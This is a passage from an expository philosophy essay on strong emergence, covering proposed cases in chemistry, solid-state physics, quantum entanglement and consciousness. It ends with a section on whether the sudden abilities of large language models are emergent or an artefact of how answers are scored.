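The region might be anywhere from 3 nanometres wide, about ten water molecules across, to 10 centimetres. The signal would arrive between 10⁻¹⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds early. Page suggests sending X-rays into one side of the region and checking whether any come out of the other side too soon, or inserting thin probes. He thinks the effect probably does not exist and would be extremely hard to detect if it did. He also worries about harming the person.

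A less exotic test would look where an emergent property would have to act to affect behaviour. Researchers could measure how often a type of channel in a nerve cell opens at a given voltage, temperature and chemical concentration, first in isolated cells and then in the brain of an awake animal. If the rates differed, and no difference in the channel's surroundings explained why, that would be evidence against closure. An influence strong enough to control behaviour should not be too small to detect. Random molecular motion at body temperature involves energies of around 0.03 electron volts, which would usually swamp a much weaker push unless many such pushes worked together.

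Critics therefore cannot consistently say both that physics counts against strong emergence and that the idea lies outside science. *Quantum mechanics, strong emergence and ontological non-reducibility* (2015) quotes Bedau's judgement that all the evidence suggests strong emergence is "scientifically irrelevant". If evidence can support that judgement, different evidence could overturn it. A strongly emergent property would be untestable in this way only if it had no physical effects.

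A positive result would still be open to dispute. Carruth (2018), in *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers*, points out that whether it revealed a new power depends partly on what a power is. If each power can produce only one kind of effect, a new effect in a complicated system is a reason to believe in a new power. But many philosophers think that one power can have very different effects in different circumstances, as a ball's roundness lets it both roll and leave a dent in clay. On that view, a reductionist could say that electrons had the power to behave oddly in brains even before they were part of one.

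Carruth adds that any evidence for emergence is provisional, because someone may later explain the odd behaviour in terms of the parts. Until then, physicists would study it as they studied beta decay, by measuring when it occurs and how strong it is.

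## Proposed cases in chemistry and solid-state physics

Broad took many of his examples of emergence from chemistry. In 1927, two years after his book appeared, the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London used Schrödinger's new equation to explain why two hydrogen atoms form a bond. Philosophers and physicists have since proposed other cases of strong emergence, including the shapes of molecules, the behaviour of crystals and the joint properties of entangled particles. In each case, scientists have difficulty deriving a property of the whole from its parts. This may be because no explanatory link exists, but they may also be relying on an approximation that nobody has fully justified, or may need a higher-level concept to find the link.

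### Quantum mechanics and the decline of British emergentism

Heitler and London considered two hydrogen nuclei a fixed distance apart, with one electron near each. Electrons are identical, so the arrangement with the electrons exchanged must be given equal weight. Combining the two arrangements in one of the ways quantum mechanics allows puts extra negative charge between the nuclei, where it attracts both. The energy is then lowest at a certain distance, so the atoms stay together. This method gives a bond about two thirds as strong as the measured one. Later calculations that also use the Schrödinger equation agree with experiment far more closely.

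In an influential 1992 history, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that such successes ended British emergentism, the movement that included Broad, Alexander and Morgan. He thought the doctrine contained no philosophical mistake and that advances in science defeated it. Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute this in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They found no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, and several that present it as support. Niels Bohr, a founder of quantum theory, wrote in 1933 that biologists must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that nobody can explain. Hilbert and Sartenaer attribute the decline to philosophical criticism, especially from the logical empiricists, who hoped to unify the sciences and distrusted appeals to natural piety.

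Whichever history is right, the hydrogen calculation counts against Broad's suspicion that chemical bonding might be emergent. Physicists had already tested Schrödinger's equation on single atoms, so they derived the bond from a law they had learned by studying other wholes, as Broad's test requires.

After this success with the simplest molecule, people arguing about later cases can start from a known equation and ask exactly where a derivation stops. One such success does not show that every chemical property has an explanation of this kind. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty was solving the equations.

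### Two molecules with the same equation

The philosopher Hendry, in *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry*, doubts that mathematical difficulty is the only obstacle. His main example is a pair of *isomers*, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and dimethyl ether each contain two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen. The oxygen sits between a carbon and a hydrogen in ethanol, and between the two carbons in dimethyl ether. Ethanol boils at about 78°C and dimethyl ether at about −24°C.

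To apply quantum mechanics to a molecule, physicists write down its *Hamiltonian*, which determines its possible energies and how its state changes over time. With only the electrical forces included, the Hamiltonian has the form

H = Σ pᵢ²/2mᵢ + Σ k qᵢqⱼ/rᵢⱼ

The first sum gives the kinetic energy of each particle, from its momentum p and mass m. The second gives the electrical energy of each pair, from their charges q and the distance r between them, where k is a constant. Each of the two molecules has 9 nuclei and 26 electrons, which form 595 pairs. Since both molecules have the same particles, they have the same Hamiltonian.

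Symmetry causes a further difficulty. Electrical forces favour no direction and do not distinguish left from right. According to *Is Chemistry Really Founded in Quantum Mechanics?* (2020), an isolated molecule in a state of definite energy therefore can be neither left-handed nor right-handed, although many real molecules are one or the other.

Chemists avoid these difficulties with the *Born-Oppenheimer approximation*. Even the lightest nucleus is about 1,800 times heavier than an electron and moves much more slowly, so chemists treat nuclei and electrons separately. They hold the nuclei still at chosen positions, solve the equation for the electrons, and calculate the energy. They then move the nuclei slightly and repeat the calculation. A structure is stable if any small change in the positions of its nuclei raises the energy.

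Hendry objects that this puts in the nuclear positions "by hand". The original equation covers both molecules, whereas the new one describes only ethanol or only the ether, because the chemist has chosen where the nuclei go. He suggests that quantum mechanics permits both structures without determining either, and that the structure itself provides the missing constraint on the electrons and nuclei, which would be downward causation. He claims only that the evidence supports this interpretation at least as well as it supports reduction.

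### What the Hamiltonian leaves out

Seifert (2020), in *The strong emergence of molecular structure*, points out that Hendry's evidence would also undermine supervenience, which Hendry's account of emergence requires. If the full Hamiltonian is the complete lower-level description, then ethanol and dimethyl ether differ at the higher level despite being identical at the lower one.

Once we distinguish a Hamiltonian from a micro-state, Hendry's argument fails and this consequence no longer follows. A Hamiltonian specifies which particles there are and how they interact, but not how they are arranged. In the same way, the glider and the R-pentomino in the Game of Life follow the same rules and behave differently only because their cells start in different arrangements. Hendry says that a complete theory of the solar system would predict the future from the laws and the planets' *current state*.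 By that standard, a quantum-mechanical prediction can also start from the molecule's current state.

The nuclear positions don't have to come from chemistry either. Seifert notes that one could in principle try every possible arrangement. This would give a single energy landscape for all molecules with these atoms, with one valley for ethanol and another for dimethyl ether. The shape of a nine-atom molecule depends on 21 numbers, so trying ten values for each would take 10²¹ calculations. Chemists start near known structures to save work. When they don't know the structure, they can use programs that search the landscape without trying every arrangement. Researchers predicted NaCl₃ this way before anyone had made it.

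Seifert also argues that even if quantum mechanics left a gap, structure would not necessarily fill it. Many quantum states are compatible with the same structure, so structure alone could not determine what the electrons do next.

It is harder to explain why nuclei have definite positions at all. Quantum mechanics allows *superpositions*, which combine several possibilities in one state, and its equation does not explain why observers find only one of them. This is the measurement problem. Alexander Franklin and Seifert have argued that the problem of molecular structure is the same problem. The survey *Emergence* calls this debatable, and *What are we talking about when we discuss the Born-Oppenheimer approximation?* (2025) replies that one must also explain why a molecule keeps the structure it starts with.

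Dimethyl ether has about half an electron volt more energy than ethanol, which raises the question of why it doesn't turn into ethanol. The energy landscape suggests that it doesn't because it would have to break a strong bond, which takes several electron volts, while random motion at room temperature typically supplies a few hundredths of one. But the landscape is calculated by holding the nuclei still, so this explanation relies on the step that Hendry questions.

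In 2020, *Is Chemistry Really Founded in Quantum Mechanics?* stated that nobody knew how to recover structure without that step. Lang, Cezar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Definition of Molecular Structure*, have since done so for a small molecule, D₃⁺, which has three heavy-hydrogen nuclei and two electrons. They treated all five particles quantum-mechanically, sampled many sets of nuclear positions, and used machine learning to find the pattern, in which the nuclei form an equilateral triangle. The symmetry of the equation does not prevent this. Similarly, many photographs of a tumbling triangular tile would blur into a disc if overlaid, although each shows a triangle.

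D₃⁺ is much simpler than ethanol, and studying it does not explain why larger molecules keep one structure rather than another. *Chemistry without the Born–Oppenheimer approximation* describes other methods that treat nuclei and electrons alike and predict molecular energies very accurately. Molecular structure therefore seems to be a case where chemists use a successful approximation that physicists have not fully justified. If the measurement problem leaves something unexplained, the gap will not be specific to molecules, since the problem also arises for a single atom.

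### The shape of water

Yates (2016), in *Demystifying emergence*, defends a kind of strong emergence that involves no gap in derivation. In a water molecule, the oxygen atom attracts electrons more strongly than the hydrogen atoms do, so each bond has a negative end at the oxygen and a positive end at the hydrogen. The *dipole moment* measures such a separation of charge. If each bond has dipole moment μ and the angle between the bonds is θ, the whole molecule has dipole moment

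2μ cos(θ/2)

With μ = 1.5 debye (the usual unit) and θ = 104.5°, this gives 1.84 debye. If the molecule were straight (θ = 180°), the two contributions would cancel, as they do in carbon dioxide. Because water molecules have a dipole moment, they turn to line up with an electric field, which is how a microwave oven heats food. Chemists work out the value for each bond from the measured value for the molecule, so the formula does not predict the figure of 1.84, but it does show why the angle matters.

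Yates argues that the bent shape gives the molecule a power that its basic physical properties do not. In Yates's view, calculating the dipole moment from distances instead of the angle still relies on this shape. The two hydrogen atoms are 1.58 bond lengths apart, so by Pythagoras's theorem the oxygen atom is 0.61 bond lengths from the line between them. Multiplying 2μ by 0.61 gives the dipole moment without mentioning an angle, but 0.61 is the value of cos(θ/2).

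Yates is right that the explanation needs the water molecule's shape. But the shape is part of the micro-state, which includes the arrangement of the parts as well as their charges. Anyone who knows where the charges are can calculate the dipole moment by adding up their contributions. Yates accepts that both the shape and the dipole moment are deducible from basic physics. His case may count as emergence if emergence is defined by new powers, but the micro-state still explains the dipole moment. The higher-level concept is also useful because it identifies what water shares with any other bent object that has charges in similar places.

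Hendry also discusses water's ability to conduct electricity. Water molecules are neutral, and a mere collection of them would not conduct. In liquid water, however, a few molecules in every billion split into charged fragments. An extra proton can then join one molecule while a different proton leaves it for the next, so charge crosses the liquid although no single proton travels far. Hendry thinks reductionists beg the question if they automatically credit the molecules with every power that results from their interactions. That is a fair complaint about powers, but the passing of protons is a step-by-step mechanism, so conductivity can still be explained in terms of the parts.

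### Crystals and broken symmetry

Physicists who study solids, which have far more parts than molecules, have long resisted the idea that particle physics makes their subject redundant. Philip Anderson's 1972 article "More Is Different" is the classic statement of this view. He argued that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean being able to reconstruct the universe from them, and that new levels of complexity may need new concepts.

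Luu and Meißner (2019), in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, read Anderson as a defender of weak emergence, although people often cite his article in support of strong emergence. They point out that he wrote that he "fully accept[ed]" reductionism. He also thought that basic laws explain new phenomena even when the explanation takes decades, as it did for superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance.

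Anderson's main example of novelty was *broken symmetry*. The laws governing atoms are the same everywhere, and a liquid looks the same on average if we shift it by any distance. A crystal looks the same only if we shift it by a whole number of atomic spacings, so it has less symmetry than the laws governing its atoms.

Ellis (2020), in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, argues that this makes the electrical and optical properties of semiconductors strongly emergent. His argument runs roughly as follows:

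1. The basic laws for the particles have a certain symmetry.
2. Averaging over the particles preserves that symmetry, unless we deliberately choose a method that breaks it.
3. The crystal lacks the symmetry.
4. Therefore, nobody can derive the crystal's properties by averaging over the basic theory.

Ellis says that physicists get the right results by adding *quasiparticles* to the theory. These are collective motions that behave like particles. The best known is the phonon, a unit of vibration in a crystal. Phonons exist only because the crystal does, so he concludes that the whole has changed what happens among its parts.

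Ellis's argument treats the symmetry of the laws as if it belonged to the micro-state. The laws do not favour any position, but a crystal's atoms are in particular positions, and averaging over those positions gives a crystal. Hendry's argument about isomers has the same flaw. Ellis also accepts that crystals form by weak emergence, as the atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement. If the arrangement follows from the parts, and the crystal's properties follow from the arrangement, then the properties follow from the parts.

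A simple model shows how phonons follow from the arrangement. Imagine a long row of atoms of mass m, a distance a apart, with each neighbouring pair connected by a spring of stiffness K. If one atom moves, the springs pull on its neighbours, so the disturbance spreads as a wave. Applying Newton's laws to each atom gives the frequency f of a wave of length λ:

f = (1/π) √(K/m) sin(πa/λ)

In quantum mechanics, such a wave can gain or lose energy only in steps of hf, where h is Planck's constant and f is the wave's frequency. Each step is one phonon. The formula for f contains only the mass of the atoms, their spacing and the forces between them. A phonon is therefore a useful higher-level concept for a motion that can be explained in terms of the atoms.

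Ellis has a better point about how physicists find such derivations. He quotes the physicist Anthony Leggett, who wrote that nobody had come close to deriving Ohm's law (the current in a wire is proportional to the voltage) without assumptions they would hardly have chosen unless they already knew the answer. Ellis thinks that needing this higher-level knowledge is enough for strong emergence.

But a derivation can be valid even if finding it required a hint. Mathematicians often guess a theorem from examples before they can prove it. The extra assumptions must be true of the particles and follow from their laws. Where physicists have not shown this, the derivation is incomplete and Leggett's complaint is justified. They then have reason to examine the approximation, but not yet to think that no link exists.

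### Effective theories

Luu and Meißner reply to Ellis with a general account of how theories at different scales are related. An *effective field theory* describes a system using only the particles or waves that matter at the energies under study. Physicists list the interactions that the symmetries allow, rank them by size, and drop those too small to affect the result at the desired accuracy. They then measure the strength of each remaining interaction or calculate it from the theory at the next smaller scale.

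Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay from the 1930s is an early example. It treats the decay of a neutron as happening at a single point, but a heavy particle, the W boson, carries the interaction across a tiny distance. Ignoring this distance introduces an error of roughly the square of the ratio between the decay's energy and the energy equivalent of the W's mass. For a neutron, these energies are about 10⁶ and 8 × 10¹⁰ electron volts, so the error is less than one part in a billion. The deeper theory, which includes the W boson, explains both why Fermi's theory works and why it fails at high energies.

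Ellis had denied that effective field theories could handle broken symmetry. Luu and Meißner (2020), in *Misconceptions on Effective Field Theories and spontaneous symmetry breaking*, reply that broken symmetry often makes these theories possible. According to a theorem of Jeffrey Goldstone, breaking a continuous symmetry produces waves that need very little energy at long wavelengths. Phonons in crystals are one example. Particles called pions, which arise from the theory of quarks, are close to another, and they are not usually cited as a reason to think that particle physics is strongly emergent.

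Physicists may have measured the strengths of the interactions in an effective theory, so the theory's success does not by itself prove that a link to the lower level exists. Calculating those strengths from the lower-level theory is better evidence. Luu and Meißner report that physicists can now calculate some of the constants for pions from the theory of quarks more precisely than they can obtain them from experiments.

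In an early version of his article, Ellis predicted that particle and nuclear physicists would never derive high-temperature superconductivity strictly from the bottom up. Luu and Meißner admitted that they had no bottom-up theory of it, but denied that this confirms strong emergence. They cited a state of the carbon nucleus that is essential for making carbon in stars. Theorists could not calculate this state from the interactions of protons and neutrons until 2011, when better methods and faster computers made it possible.

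They are right that an unsolved problem is weak evidence for a missing link. But they also compare strong emergence to astrology, saying it makes no testable predictions. Ellis's prediction is testable because a successful derivation would refute it.

### Entangled particles

Entanglement looks like a more promising case because the obstacle is neither a long calculation nor a doubtful approximation. Electrons have a property called spin, and measuring it along any direction gives one of two results, "up" or "down". Two electrons can share a *singlet* state, in which their total spin is zero, or one of several *triplet* states, in which it is one. In the usual notation, the singlet and one of the triplets are

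singlet: (↑↓ − ↓↑)/√2

triplet: (↑↓ + ↓↑)/√2

In both states, measuring either electron alone gives "up" half the time, whichever direction we choose. Measuring both electrons along the vertical always gives opposite results in either state. Along a horizontal direction, the singlet still gives opposite results, but this triplet gives matching ones. So the two pairs differ, even though each electron taken separately is the same in both.

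*Atomism versus Holism in Science and Philosophy* (2009) concludes that whether two particles have total spin zero does not supervene on their individual spins. *Quantum mechanics, strong emergence and ontological non-reducibility* goes further and treats such properties as strongly emergent, adding that they are common and important. For example, a molecule's vibrations depend on the entangled state of its electrons and nuclei, and water's vibrations help explain why it is transparent.

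These properties refute the idea that a whole is nothing more than its parts described one at a time. But strong emergence requires a property to depend on the micro-state without an explanatory link, and total spin does not meet this requirement under either of two descriptions of the micro-state. If the micro-state contains only a separate description of each electron, the total spin does not supervene on it, so the dependence is missing. If it also includes the joint state of the pair, a short calculation gives the total spin, so there is an explanatory link.

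The joint state gives the probability of every combination of results, in every pair of directions, so including it in the base is unlike the collapse problem, where the answer is put into the base as a special disposition added to explain one property. *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024) suggests that entanglement could help explain consciousness, but it still calls this kind of emergence "a direct consequence of the physics" of entangled systems. Broad would not have counted it as emergent, because physicists use the same rule to combine any two quantum systems and could learn that rule from a system as simple as a helium atom.

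## Consciousness as a proposed case

In his 2002 paper on emergence, Chalmers wrote that there is "exactly one clear case" of strong emergence, and that it is consciousness. By consciousness he means experience, so a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste a lemon or have a headache. Consciousness seems different from a molecule's shape, a crystal's vibrations and water's ability to conduct electricity, which all come down to where particles are and how they move.

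David Chalmers argues that an unlimited reasoner who knew every physical fact and every fact about consciousness could deduce everything else, including the facts of chemistry, biology and economics. But the physical facts alone would not let the reasoner deduce how anything feels. C. D. Broad had similarly argued that a mathematical archangel could work out the structure of ammonia and its effects on the nerves of the nose, but not what it smells like.

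### What physical accounts explain

Chalmers (1995) wrote that people widely agree that experience arises from a physical basis, but that nobody has a good explanation of why it does. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, gives a general reason for this. Scientists can explain how the brain tells colours apart or produces speech by finding the mechanism that does the job. He calls these the easy problems, although many of them remain unsolved. The *hard problem* is why any of this activity comes with experience instead of going on "in the dark". His argument is short:

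1. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
3. Therefore, no physical account can explain consciousness.

Structure here means arrangement in space and time, and function means the part that something plays in producing behaviour.

Mechanics can explain the pressure of a gas because pressure is defined in terms of force. Life is roughly defined by what organisms do, so once biologists have explained how an organism grows, repairs itself and reproduces, they have explained what makes it alive. Chalmers says that such concepts provide a "conceptual hook" for a physical explanation, and he thinks the concept of experience provides none. A complete account of what the brain does when someone is in pain would explain why they wince, cry out and remember the pain, but one could still ask why it hurts.

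If this argument works, it is better evidence for strong emergence than a failed search for an explanation. Like Bell's theorem, it would apply even to theories nobody has thought of yet, provided they too concern structure and function.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects line 2. He holds that once scientists have explained everything people do and say, including why they insist they are conscious, nothing is left to explain. Chalmers replies that this assumes only behaviour needs explaining, and that each person's own experience needs explaining too. He admits that the debate usually ends here in a clash of intuitions, though he thinks the large majority of philosophers and scientists share his.

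Strong intuitions have been wrong before. Vitalists once found it obvious that life could not come from lifeless matter. Strawson (2006), in *Realistic Monism*, replies that biologists can explain everything about life except experience. He adds that many thinkers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries readily treated animal bodies as machines, yet experience puzzled people then as much as it does now. This weakens the comparison with vitalism, but the puzzle may still have a solution even though it has lasted for centuries.

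### The knowledge argument

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) imagined a brilliant scientist called Mary who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky. Then she leaves the room and sees colours for herself. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something.

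Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, put the argument in this form:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Some facts about other people are unknown to her at that point, since seeing colours for herself teaches her something about them.
3. Therefore, a complete physical account leaves out some truths about other people.

The argument is about other people's experience of red, because they had been seeing red all along and there were no facts about Mary's own experience of it until she had one. Jackson also stresses that Mary does not lack logical skill. On seeing a tomato, she would not think that she could have worked out earlier, with a little more effort, what seeing red is like.

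David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities, such as being able to imagine red, rather than learning a fact. Someone who learns to ride a bicycle likewise gains an ability without discovering a new truth about bicycles.

Jackson answered with another story, in which Mary once heard a lecture on whether anyone can know other people's minds. After seeing the tomato, she thinks she knows what others experience, but then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising from a single case. Her abilities don't change while she worries, so she must be wondering about something else, apparently a fact about other people. This is a good answer, though Jackson granted that he had no proof that she learns a fact.

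Jackson later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argues that one could in principle deduce "the redness of our reds" from enough physical information. Light enters Mary's eyes, changes her brain and leaves a memory trace, all of which has a physical explanation. Jackson proposes, as a rough rule, that opinions should not go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. If purely physical causes explain Mary's new opinion about red, she has no good reason to think it concerns anything nonphysical.

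He also explains what he thinks misled his earlier intuition. A visitor has to collect and compare a lot of information to find out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year. Jackson now thinks that seeing red also gives people information about complicated relations, among events inside them, but does so at a glance. It therefore feels like learning about a simple inner quality, which no physical description seems to include.

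Jackson's rule gives a reason to think that a deduction exists, but he does not provide the deduction. The reason also depends on Mary's new knowledge having only physical causes, and anyone who thinks that experiences affect the brain will deny that.

### The conceivability argument

In philosophy, a *zombie* is a being that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. It would behave exactly like that person and would even say that it was conscious. Chalmers does not think zombies exist, and he thinks the actual laws of nature probably rule them out. His argument requires only that they are possible in a broader sense:

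1. Zombies are conceivable, which means that the idea contains no contradiction, even on reflection.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible, perhaps in a universe with different laws.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. Therefore, consciousness is not physical.

Line 1 is enough for strong emergence as Chalmers defines it. If all the physical facts could hold without contradiction while the experience was missing, nobody could deduce the experience from those facts. Lines 2 and 3 are needed only to refute physicalism.

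Many physicalists accept line 1 and reject line 2. They point out that people can conceive of water turning out not to be H₂O, but if water is H₂O, nothing else could have been water. Similarly, pain might be a certain brain process even though nobody could discover this by reasoning alone.

Chalmers objects that identifying pain with a brain process is unlike identifying water with H₂O. Someone who knew the position of every particle could deduce that the liquid in rivers and lakes is H₂O, but not that pain is a brain process. The pain identity would therefore be a basic principle of the theory. Elsewhere in science, he says, basic principles are laws connecting different properties. Some physicalists, including David Papineau, reply that identities need no explanation. For example, we don't need a law to explain why Mark Twain was always in the same room as Samuel Clemens.

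If Papineau is right, an experience and its brain process are the same thing, so no law connects them, and it is a mistake to ask why a particular brain process comes with pain. But researchers would still have to match experiences with brain processes to find out which are identical, and they could not derive the matches from anything more basic. Chalmers points out that such a theory would explain experience in much the same way as a theory with basic laws.

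It is also hard to be sure that zombies are conceivable, because people can overlook a contradiction. Someone might think they can conceive of a largest prime number until they see Euclid's proof that there isn't one. In 1982, Jackson preferred the story about Mary partly because people disagreed about zombies, and he noted that the philosopher Robert Kirk had once shared the intuition but later doubted it. We could be certain that zombies involve no contradiction only if we already knew that nobody can derive experience from the physical facts. The argument therefore needs independent support, such as the claim that physical accounts explain only structure and function.

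### Laws linking brain and experience

Chalmers thinks that basic laws, which he calls *psychophysical laws*, connect brain states with experiences. These would be trans-ordinal laws in Broad's sense. Some critics object that nothing could connect two such different things. Chalmers replies that physicists have found no hidden connection behind gravity either and simply accept the law.

A science built on such laws might explain experience or only record which experiences accompany which brain states, depending partly on how general the laws are. A table pairing each of a million brain states with a shade of colour would only record correlations. But suppose researchers found a short rule by which the similarity between two patterns of brain activity determined how similar two colours looked. The rule would replace a million facts with one, so it would count as some explanation on Friedman's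 account. An interventionist could also use it to work out how changing the brain would change the experience. Chalmers expects researchers to look for simple principles of this kind behind the correlations.

Jackson also imagines Fred, who sees two colours in ripe tomatoes where everyone else sees one. To Fred, the two differ as much as yellow and blue. Researchers who knew such a rule might predict this difference from his brain, but they still would not know what either colour looks like.

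Stating the psychophysical laws more fully would not help. Paul Churchland objected to the knowledge argument on the grounds that Mary would still learn something on her release even if a dualist had lectured her about the mind over her black-and-white television. Jackson agreed, and replied that no such lecture could tell her everything about experience. Likewise, Mary could memorise the law that a certain brain state comes with the experience of red, and use it to predict who is seeing red, without knowing what red looks like. By contrast, anyone who understands the words in the gas law can deduce everything about the pressure.

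Psychophysical laws are also harder to test than laws in chemistry. Chemists can see that silver chloride is white, but researchers learn about someone else's experience only from what that person says and does. If experience has no effect on the brain, as Chalmers acknowledges, different psychophysical laws could give people very different experiences without changing anything they say. Researchers can directly compare a proposed law only with their own experiences. They can reasonably assume that other brains obey the same law, since an exception for one brain would complicate the law, but nobody can observe that they do.

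A well-supported psychophysical law linking a brain state to pain could therefore explain why one person is in pain and another is not, in the same sense that a law about silver chloride explains the colour of a sample. It would not explain why that brain state comes with pain at all, because that is the regularity the law describes.

### Strawson's argument against brute emergence

Strawson thinks that nothing could emerge by a basic law of this kind. He calls himself a physicalist, but by this he means that experience is itself physical and that physicists' descriptions do not capture everything about matter. His argument runs roughly as follows:

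1. Experience is real, and it is physical.
2. Everything physical consists of the basic constituents of matter.
3. If experience arises from those constituents, something about them, and them alone, must account for it.
4. Nothing about constituents wholly without experience could account for it.
5. Therefore, at least some basic constituents of matter already involve experience.

Strawson's model of emergence is liquidity. No single water molecule is liquid, but it is easy to understand how molecules that slide past one another make up a liquid. He says this is as easy as getting a cricket team from eleven things that are not cricket teams. The molecules and the liquid have the same general kinds of properties, such as shape, mass and motion. Strawson thinks that getting experience from wholly non-experiential matter would be as great a change as getting an object that has size from points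 with no size, and that both are equally absurd.

He then extends the claim from some constituents to all of them, because he would bet against nature containing two such different kinds of thing at its most basic level. This makes him a panpsychist, though he does not believe that stones and tables have experiences of their own.

One might reply that matter has no experience but is disposed to produce it when arranged as a brain. Strawson answers that this only rewords the claim, since something about matter must give it that disposition. Taylor made a similar complaint about crediting sodium with a disposition to form a soluble compound.

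An emergentist can reject line 3. Emergentists agree that the parts matter, since a psychophysical law would specify which arrangements of parts come with which experiences. But they deny that the parts must account for experience without a further law. Strawson argues that brute emergence would be a miracle every time it happened. He adds that a miracle that happened with perfect regularity would be a contradiction, because miracles violate laws of nature. But if experience arises according to a basic law of nature, it does not violate one.

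Strawson also warns that if emergence can be brute, anything might happen, and worthless metal might turn into gold. This does not follow, because accepting one unexplained law does not require expecting exceptions to the others. He is willing to accept that the basic properties of matter have no explanation, so he needs a reason to allow unexplained facts about the parts but not about how they give rise to wholes. He claims that experience cannot come from wholly non-experiential matter, but admits that he has "nothing more to say" to anyone who questions this.

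He does argue from simplicity that, since experience certainly exists and there is no evidence that matter is wholly non-experiential, we should not assume that it is. But nobody has evidence that electrons have experiences either, so simplicity does not clearly favour his view over a basic law.

Part of the dispute is about the word "emergence". Strawson says anyone who applies it to a brute connection has joined the "Humpty Dumpty army", after the Lewis Carroll character who makes words mean whatever he likes. Emergentists could give up the word and still hold that a basic law connects brains with experiences.

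Panpsychism may not avoid brute emergence. The philosopher Philip Goff replied to Strawson that panpsychists must explain how large-scale experiences arise from tiny ones, and that this is arguably just as unintelligible as experience arising from matter that has none. Even if every particle in a brain had its own experience, it would be unclear why there was also a single person who saw, heard and thought. Philosophers call this the *combination problem*. Chalmers, who finds such views appealing, considers it their most serious difficulty, since one might expect a "jagged collection of phenomenal spikes" instead of a unified experience. Strawson hopes that human experience arises from simpler experience as liquidity arises from molecules, but he grants that his proposal adds no detailed understanding and contains nothing scientists can test.

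### Three responses to the gap

People who agree about all the findings of neuroscience can still respond differently to the apparent gap between physical facts and experience:

| Response | Why brain states come with experiences | Whether experience is strongly emergent |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the gap | Experience follows from what the brain does | No |
| Accept a basic law | The law connects them, and nothing explains the law | Yes |
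| Enrich the description of the parts | The parts already involve experience, or something close to it | No, if there is an explanation of how the parts' experiences combine |

Denying the gap does not weaken the critics' argument about scientific explanation. If Dennett or the later Jackson is right, an explanatory link exists between brain states and experience, as it does between molecules and pressure. Experience is then consistent with the claim that a macro-state has a scientific explanation only if there is such a link.

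A richer description of the parts does not challenge this claim either, and Strawson himself sets at least as strict a condition on emergence. If electrons have experiences, a complete micro-state must include them. Those experiences could then provide the link, if someone solved the combination problem. But the link would depend on features of matter that no physical experiment reveals, so it is doubtful whether it would give a *scientific* explanation.

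Only the response that accepts a basic law challenges the critics. If doctors use a psychophysical law to explain why one patient feels pain during an operation and another does not, they have explained a macro-state that has no explanatory link to the micro-state, unless critics can show that the law merely predicts the pain. The same dispute arose over silver chloride, but chemists later derived several of its properties. Chalmers intends his argument about structure and function to show that no physical theory could allow a similar derivation of pain.

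## Whether the surprising abilities of large language models can be explained from their parts

A large language model is a computer program, and people wrote the rules that its parts follow. By contrast, chemists had to discover the laws that govern silver and chlorine, and nobody knows whether a basic law connects brains with experience. A language model takes in text and predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its parts are simple units called neurons, and the connections between them have *weights*, numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. During training, a program gradually adjusts billions of weights so that the model predicts its training text better. Nobody chooses the final values, and the model's abilities often surprise the people who built it.

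When people call an ability of a large language model emergent, they may mean that it appeared abruptly as models grew, that nobody predicted it, or that nobody could explain it from the weights, even in principle. Only the third would make it strongly emergent. An abrupt or surprising change can have a complete explanation, as the freezing of water does.

### Sudden jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and said that nobody could therefore predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples was arithmetic in GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, report that when adding three-digit numbers, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the answers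 right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Experts also made wrong predictions. In one test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested changing it. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without those changes.

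These examples compare large models with small ones, whereas strong emergence is a relation between a whole and its own parts. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which people had only ever built large models. They would never have seen a jump, but the models would have the same abilities, with the same causes.

### The measurement objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a test gives credit only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, which is a simplification, the chance of credit is p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

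| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Between the top two rows, per-token accuracy rises only slightly, but the score rises more than fivefold. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, the model would get about one answer in a thousand right, so it would probably score zero on a test with a hundred questions.

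Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with size. Adding more test questions let them detect that even the small models did better than chance. They also examined reported cases from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of them appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the correct option most probable.

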